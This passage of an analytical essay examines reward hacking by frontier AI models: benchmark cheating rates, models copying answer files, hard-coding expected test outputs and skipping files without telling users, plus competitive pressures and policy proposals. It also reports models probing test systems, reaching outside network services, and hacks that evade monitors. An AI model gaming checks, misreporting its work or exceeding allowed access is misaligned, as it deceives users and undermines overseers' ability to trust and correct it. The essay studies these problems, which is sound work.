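Thaman's benchmark is more useful for seeing where the cheating comes from. It tested 13 somewhat older models on multi-step jobs such as searching server logs or training a small prediction model, and cheating rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, cheated only 0.6 percent of the time. After that initial training, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly by having it imitate good answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. The percentages are consistent with 180 tasks per model, which would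 mean one hack by V3 and 25 by R1-Zero.

This difference is large, but the two models' later training differed in more than the amount of reinforcement learning. It also doesn't show that a developer must give up reinforcement learning, and the skills it teaches, to get a low rate of cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost certainly went through a good deal of reinforcement learning and didn't cheat at all in this test.

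Thaman also found that closing loopholes with simple measures, such as removing files the agent didn't need to see, cut the hacking rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7 percent. That implies a fall from about 6.5 to 0.8 percent. The models' success rate didn't drop.

In one task, the agent had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps without cheating. OpenAI's o3 found a file containing the answers and copied them in two steps. When Thaman removed the file, o3 solved the task properly, so the shortcut had saved it about six steps rather than made up for a missing ability. Because this test used finished models, it doesn't show what closing the same loopholes during training would do.

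### Why the rates differ so much

The same model can do well in one test and badly in another. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6 percent of the AI Security Institute's runs, slightly less often than GPT-5.4, but it went too far in 48 percent of OpenAI's. Some of the difference comes from how hard the tasks are. OpenAI deliberately included impossible tasks, whereas Thaman chose tasks that could be solved honestly. When a configuration error made a task impossible in the institute's testing, a model kept looking for a workaround until its code reached internet services outside the institute's systems and set off a security alert.

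The wording of the prompt also affects how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 tasks in offensive cybersecurity, with three versions of the instructions. The models cheated 33.0 percent of the time under ordinary instructions and 8.5 percent under the strictest, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Four of the models cheated more under the strict wording. Others stopped searching the web and started probing the test's own systems.

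Testers also disagree about what counts as cheating. Kouremetis includes looking up a published solution, even under the ordinary instructions, which apparently didn't forbid it. Thaman counts reading an answer file as a hack even if the model could have solved the task without it. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn’t do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of files and looked for skipped work that the agents didn't report, which many tests would miss. In two-thirds of runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those it didn't tell the user. Runs with such false reports missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs in which the agent opened every file.

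Finally, testers can count only the cheating they find. Kouremetis examined 1,518 attempts individually and found cheating in 37.1 percent of successful attempts under ordinary instructions. An earlier study of similar tasks had found it in 3.4 percent of successful attempts. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits whose use a program can detect, which avoids relying on human readers or model judges, since both can be unreliable. But this method detects only cheating that uses the planted exploits.

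A developer can't show that it has reduced cheating by comparing its models' cheating rate on one test with a rival's on another. Even within a single test, which model cheats more may depend on the setting. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) used eight settings partly for this reason, and found that all the frontier models exploited badly specified tasks at least some of the time.

### Scores recalculated without the cheating

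Cheating also distorts the capability scores needed to judge how much preventing it weakens a model. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts in which it cheated.

| Treatment of cheated attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
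|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer reports that under this rule, Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. If METR had accepted the cheating, Sol's score would have been at least 24 times as high. A developer that trained only the cheating out of Sol could therefore have seen that higher score fall by 96 percent without the model losing any real ability.

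The effect is so large because METR estimates the horizon from a curve of success rates against task length, and the cheating affected several of the longest tasks, which largely determine where the curve falls to 50 percent. Discarding the cheated attempts left METR with no data for some of these tasks, so the middle estimate is very uncertain. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a reliable measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

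Kouremetis found a smaller distortion across many models. Removing passes that involved cheating lowered the models' average pass rate from 41.5 percent to 26.1 percent. Cheating had inflated some individual scores as much as fivefold.

Counting every cheated pass as a failure can also understate a model's ability, because a model may cheat on a task it could have solved without cheating. When Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub on SWE-Bench Pro, the model that had copied 351 solutions still solved 237 of those tasks. Scoring the copies as failures would have removed all 351 passes, about three times the 114 it lost when GitHub was blocked.

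The same correction could matter for Claude Opus 4.8 Max. According to Rogero, Cursor, which makes a code editor, audited the model's 731 attempts on that benchmark. Cursor's auditing model judged that 63 percent of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution. Treating those as failures would leave 37 of every 100 passes. If Opus could solve as large a share of those tasks without retrieving a solution as the model that Dan and colleagues retested, it would keep about 80.

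## Commercial pressure and the toleration of remaining cheating

The lowest cheating rate Gray Swan measured was 0.8 percent, for GPT-6.2 Astra, so even the cleanest models cheat sometimes. Developers may be unable to find the remaining cheating, or they may have decided that looking for it would help their rivals too much. How much competition is to blame depends partly on what customers reward.

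### What customers reward

A customer who asks a coding agent to repair a program and gets a faked test result hasn't received what they paid for, and can easily switch to a rival's model. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a post that collects cases from several companies, argues that developers have a strong incentive to fix many kinds of hacking, because it makes their models less usable and is one of the bottlenecks to getting more out of reinforcement learning. Wu and Tang's experiments support the second reason. Phi-4-mini learned far less when it could use the loophole than when the loophole was closed, so a developer interested only in profit would close it.

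Employees add to the pressure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost more researchers if it had not paused training in August. Staff can read the training logs, so they can also press companies about problems that customers never see.

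The opposing argument is that customers pay only for the removal of cheating they notice. The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested often skipped files without telling the user, and a user who receives a plausible review has no reason to complain. Suppose, hypothetically, that a repair would save customers $10 million, but they would notice only a fifth of the damage. The developer can then expect to earn perhaps $2 million from the repair. If making the repair delays a release at a cost of $3 million, the developer will skip the repair, even though customers would have paid for it had they noticed all the damage.

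Everyone can see scores and release dates. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers switch to a more capable product. Cheating can also raise scores, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

A developer in this position has reason to prefer a cheap fix, such as training away the visible hacks without checking whether the hidden ones go too, since complaints will stop whether or not they do. Market pressure therefore probably works well against crude, common hacks like overwriting a test, but poorly against skipped work and subtle faults that pass for success.

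### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) shows how competition can reduce safety even when everyone wants to avoid a disaster. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. The enmity e measures how much a team minds losing to a safe rival.

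If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each team chooses

s = μ / (ne)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose half of full safety and four teams choose a quarter.

If all the capabilities are public, the result depends on the leader's margin over the second team, Δ. The second team can win by setting its safety just below s − Δ, which makes victory worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays only when es is greater than Δ, and the most safety the leader can choose without inviting a challenge is

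s = Δ / e

again up to a limit of 1. With two teams and the same values as before, the average margin is a third, so average safety falls from a half to a third once capabilities become public. More knowledge of who is ahead makes the race more dangerous.

One can apply the second formula to training tasks by measuring safety in time. If full checking takes a month, about as long as Anthropic's April freeze, and e is 1, a leader with a two-week margin would do half the checking, and one with a month or more would do all of it. Amodei describes the leading US companies as rarely more than a few months apart. On these assumptions, a leader could often take a month for repairs, but a company level with its rivals could not.

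Several of the model's assumptions fit the industry well. The leading companies are closely matched, they can see one another's scores, and delay is expensive. Enmity is also high between some competitors. For example, Amodei opposes stopping development partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

Other parts of the model fit badly, including its assumption that safety always slows a team down. Closing a common loophole can produce a better AI system for the same computing power, so the model applies only to later rounds of checking, when each further repair takes more time than it saves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses a simpler comparison that has the same weakness. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is each company's best choice whatever the others do, but every company is better off fixing a crude hack,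 regardless of its rivals' choices.

In the model, the competition also ends once one developer wins. AI companies release new systems every few months, so a company that releases late loses some customers for a while but can win them back if it has a reputation for honest systems. Ordinary reward hacking mainly harms the developer's own customers, so the developer has more reason to prevent it than to prevent the shared disaster in the model.

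Finally, each team in the model chooses its own level of safety and knows what it is, but a developer doesn't know how many of its environments reward cheating. Some of the cheating a developer seems to tolerate may be cheating it hasn't found.

### Four reasons why cheating remains

A developer deliberately accepts some reward hacking when it finds a hack, weighs the benefit of fixing it against the delay, and releases the model anyway. To prove this, an investigator would need dated records showing that staff had confirmed the hack before release and knew of a workable fix.

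Cheating can also remain because nobody detected it. The monitoring logs would then contain no flags, but a better monitor run on the old episodes would find hacks. Undetected cheating may become more common. After its summer incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of such severe misalignment, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

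A third possibility is that monitors raise flags faster than people can review them. In that case, the records would show old, unanswered flags, or more dismissals during busy weeks. Hiring reviewers would reduce the hacking even if the monitor stayed the same.

Environment owners and vendors may also earn more by delivering many tasks than by delivering sound ones. If so, the share of faulty tasks should vary with how a developer pays its vendors. A developer could test this by paying some vendors for each task delivered and others only for tasks that survive a month of training. Inside the company, it could check whether owners dismiss flags on their own environments more often than neutral reviewers do.

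Competition can cause all four. A company in a hurry may hire too few reviewers, buy in bulk and spend little on looking for unknown hacks, without ever deciding to accept a particular one. The four problems are still worth distinguishing because each needs a different remedy. More reviewers won't find a hack that no monitor flags, and a better monitor only adds to the backlog of alerts if nobody has time to read them.

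### Sorting the known cases

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, is the clearest example of a developer releasing a model with a known cheating problem. The model sometimes special-cased tests, writing code that returned the answers a test expected instead of solving the general problem. Anthropic described this behavior in the system card, the safety report published with the model, and attributed it to reward hacking during training.

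*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes a case in which Anthropic asked the model to speed up a training script. The model made the script seven times faster, but its further changes caused some tests of the calculations to fail, so it wrote the expected numbers into the code. Many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, also complained of reward hacking.

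The cheating remained first because Anthropic detected it late in training, and then because Anthropic released the model despite knowing about it. Competition probably made retraining look more expensive, but Anthropic hasn't published how it made that decision. Customers noticed the cheating, and Anthropic later expanded its monitoring to every environment. This is some evidence that the market influenced Anthropic, though it also had safety reasons for the change.

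Competition explains less about a more recent failure, in which errors exposed models' chain of thought (CoT) to the graders. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, reports that one error affected about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and had also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed fewer than 0.01 percent of Opus 4.6's episodes near the end of its training. Opus 4's reasoning had been exposed too, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this.

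Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error should have taken a few person-hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable process for catching such environments would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It suggests inspecting 100 random samples of what the graders received. At the larger error's rate of 8 percent, the chance that all 100 would look clean is about 1 in 4,000. At the smaller error's rate of 0.01 percent, the chance is about 99 in 100, so the inspection would probably have missed it.

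Redwood guesses that many teams were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them, though it calls this wild speculation. The guess fits a passage from Anthropic, quoted by a reader under the post, in which Anthropic places the fault in three parts of the training mix: office tasks, tasks that use a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering environments.

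These errors exposed reasoning and didn't reward cheating, but the same lack of checking can let an environment with a weak grader into training. The check would take two person-weeks, which is too little to affect a race between companies with thousands of staff, so the work involved can't explain why Anthropic went without it. Haste might explain why nobody was responsible for it. Redwood also says the errors don't represent Anthropic's safety work in general, since protecting the chain of thought wasn't a top priority there, and praises the company for reporting them.

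The table sorts these and other cases. The last column gives the evidence that would settle the matter.

| Case | Likeliest explanation | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet special-cases tests | Late detection, then a deliberate release | Anthropic's comparison of release with retraining |
| Anthropic's reviewers dismiss correct flags before the April freeze | Too little review capacity | Dismissal rates in busy and quiet weeks |
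| Anthropic's graders receive the model's reasoning | Failure to detect, with no clear owner | Who was responsible for checking |
| Anthropic's audits miss the misalignment behind its summer incidents | Failure to detect | Which training tasks, if any, encouraged it |
| OpenAI's agents share a message board for months | Failure to detect | Whether any alert went unread |
| Vendors sell hastily built environments, as Brown and others describe | Payment for volume | Fault rates under different contracts |
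| Developers train with weak rubric graders | Deliberate, to save money | Which developers do this, and how much hacking follows |
| Alibaba blocks suspicious commands but leaves the network on | Deliberate, to allow legitimate work | How much hacking the block misses |

*The Pacing of the Frontier* says OpenAI's message board was discovered after the attack on Hugging Face, so the case counts as a failure to detect. It is harder to classify released models with high cheating rates, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7, without knowing what their developers knew before release.

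No record in these cases shows a developer leaving a particular hack in place because a rival might release first. However, companies would rather admit missing a fault than keeping one, so the table probably understates how often developers leave hacks in place deliberately.

### What developers say about their rivals

Anthropic has said that competition affects its safety commitments. Its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to stop training a model that reached a set capability threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, published on February 24, 2026, reported that the company was abandoning this commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid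 slowing development* reported that the new policy allows more flexible responses, and that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

The pledge covered dangerous capabilities, not faulty graders. But if competition keeps a company from promising to stop over a dangerous model, it is unlikely to make that promise over a few hundred hackable tasks.

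In July, 1,386 employees of several companies made a similar point in a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing it deliberately. Nolan reports that the signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and that both their companies endorsed the letter within hours.

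The letter is good evidence that people inside these companies feel the pressure, since many of them have little to gain personally from saying so. It is weaker evidence about reward hacking, because the signatories were worried about AI that automates AI research. They also asked for the means to slow down later rather than a slowdown now.

Companies sometimes hold back despite commercial pressure. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic delayed Mythos for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. In his November essay, Amodei adds that the company has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees only in part, arguing that Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

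### Six weeks or three days

In the same essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from text before reinforcement learning begins. The delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in such a close race, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be almost half of it.

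The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, arrived at a much smaller number. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in the group's model, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The figure is small because Anthropic's staff and existing models can continue improving methods during the six weeks, and the next training run will benefit from those improvements.

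The forecast is about when AI will become dangerous, while Anthropic's competitive loss depends on when its next product reaches customers and what rivals are selling by then. Suppose, for illustration, that the new model would bring in an extra $100 million a week. Releasing it six weeks late would lose Anthropic $600 million in sales, even if the delay postponed dangerous AI by only three days. A company far behind the leader could lose half its customers through a delay without changing the forecast.

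The loss could also be close to zero. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would use the six weeks to train those further, as it might have done anyway. Anthropic would also lose little ground if the other leading companies were late too, and another reader pointed out that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by a similar amount in the autumn.

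Investors may have welcomed the delay. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) notes that Amodei announced it less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. A newly listed company can benefit from looking careful, but it also has shareholders who want the next model soon.

Only part of the delay's cost can be attributed to removing reward hacking, since much of the time is for protecting the weights. The delay shows that a leading company can postpone its main project by six weeks without a law or an agreement with its rivals. In February Anthropic gave up the promise to stop, and in November it chose to wait, so competition may restrict what companies promise more than what they do. However, a voluntary delay is less reliable than a promise, because the company can choose not to delay next time.

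### Proposals to share the cost

A company that checks its training tasks more carefully than its rivals bears the delay alone. One proposal is to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares these evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. The evaluators would verify that a company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to giving this access without waiting for others, and Amodei wants governments to require it of every frontier company. Lifland supports such a requirement.

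Evaluators could see the unanswered flags and supplier contracts needed to tell the four explanations apart. If every company had to admit evaluators, skipping checks would also be harder to hide. But they can't check every task themselves. At the rate Dan and colleagues worked, five full-time evaluators would need about 17 months to go through the GitHub tasks that DeepSeek used for V3.2. They would have to rely on samples, which reveal common faults but miss rare ones. Without a legal requirement, companies can also refuse them access, including the companies with the most to hide.

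Developers could also publish hacking rates, so that customers can pay for more honest models that they couldn't otherwise identify. But if developers report rates from their own training, those that monitor most carefully will look worst. Suppose one developer's model hacks in 4 percent of episodes and its monitor catches 80 percent of the hacks, while a rival's model hacks in 6 percent and its monitor catches 30 percent. The first developer would report a rate of 3.2 percent and the second 1.8 percent.

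An outside test like Gray Swan's avoids this problem, but developers can optimise for it. Redwood Research warns that selecting against the hacking developers can see may just push a model towards misbehaviour that is more likely to go undetected. Testers would need to keep changing their tasks and compare the results with samples of real work, which is more expensive than running the same benchmark every month.

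Legal liability could make developers pay for some of the damage customers notice only later. Amodei wants AI companies to remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even when they comply with AI-specific laws. Mowshowitz agrees but doubts that liability alone is enough. A customer harmed by reward hacking would have to discover the faked work and then trace it to the developer's carelessness, which is difficult when the developer holds the training records.

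Common standards for environments would reduce the cost and let developers share it. Vendors now follow different technical frameworks for different buyers. With one standard, a vendor could show once that its grader rejects empty answers and that the model can't reach the reference solution. If four developers bought the same task, each would pay about $14, a quarter of the roughly $55 per task that Dan and colleagues' engineers cost.

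Developers pay a large premium for exclusive tasks because they don't want to share them, so they are more likely to agree on how to test an environment than to pool the environments themselves. A fixed standard would also go out of date quickly, as Rajan's audits did, so a year-old certificate may be of little use. Certification would be harder for small vendors to afford than for large ones.

Coordinated pacing is the most ambitious proposal. In the race model, if every team delays by the same amount, the margins between them don't change, so each can add safety without losing its place. Amodei argues that this would give companies time for safety work without giving up their commercial advantage, but concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law is an obstacle, since rivals that agree to release products more slowly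 can look like a cartel.

Critics also question Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Amodei made the proposal while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions to build the largest models may not be the best sales pitch anyway. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that Anthropic's earlier call for a slowdown wasn't genuine. A self-interested proposal can still be sound, but these doubts are a good reason to have someone other than the leading company set the rules and verify compliance.

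Pacing within one country also leaves foreign rivals free to continue. Amodei estimates that US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore an international agreement. Checking training tasks takes far less time. Even several rounds of repairs lasting a month each would fit within the US lead, so foreign competition is a weaker objection for reward hacking than for the larger dangers that concern the AI Futures Project.

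The method of pacing matters too. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates, using the AI Futures Project's model, that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (ASI) by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Such a rule wouldn't necessarily give environment reviewers more time, since the company could keep training models and buying new tasks during the wait.

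Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that pacing should be predictable and verifiable, and that companies must use the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place. For reward hacking, that would mean requiring developers to finish specific work during the delay, such as clearing the queue of flagged environments before the next training run. Otherwise a developer could spend the whole delay buying more environments from the same vendors.
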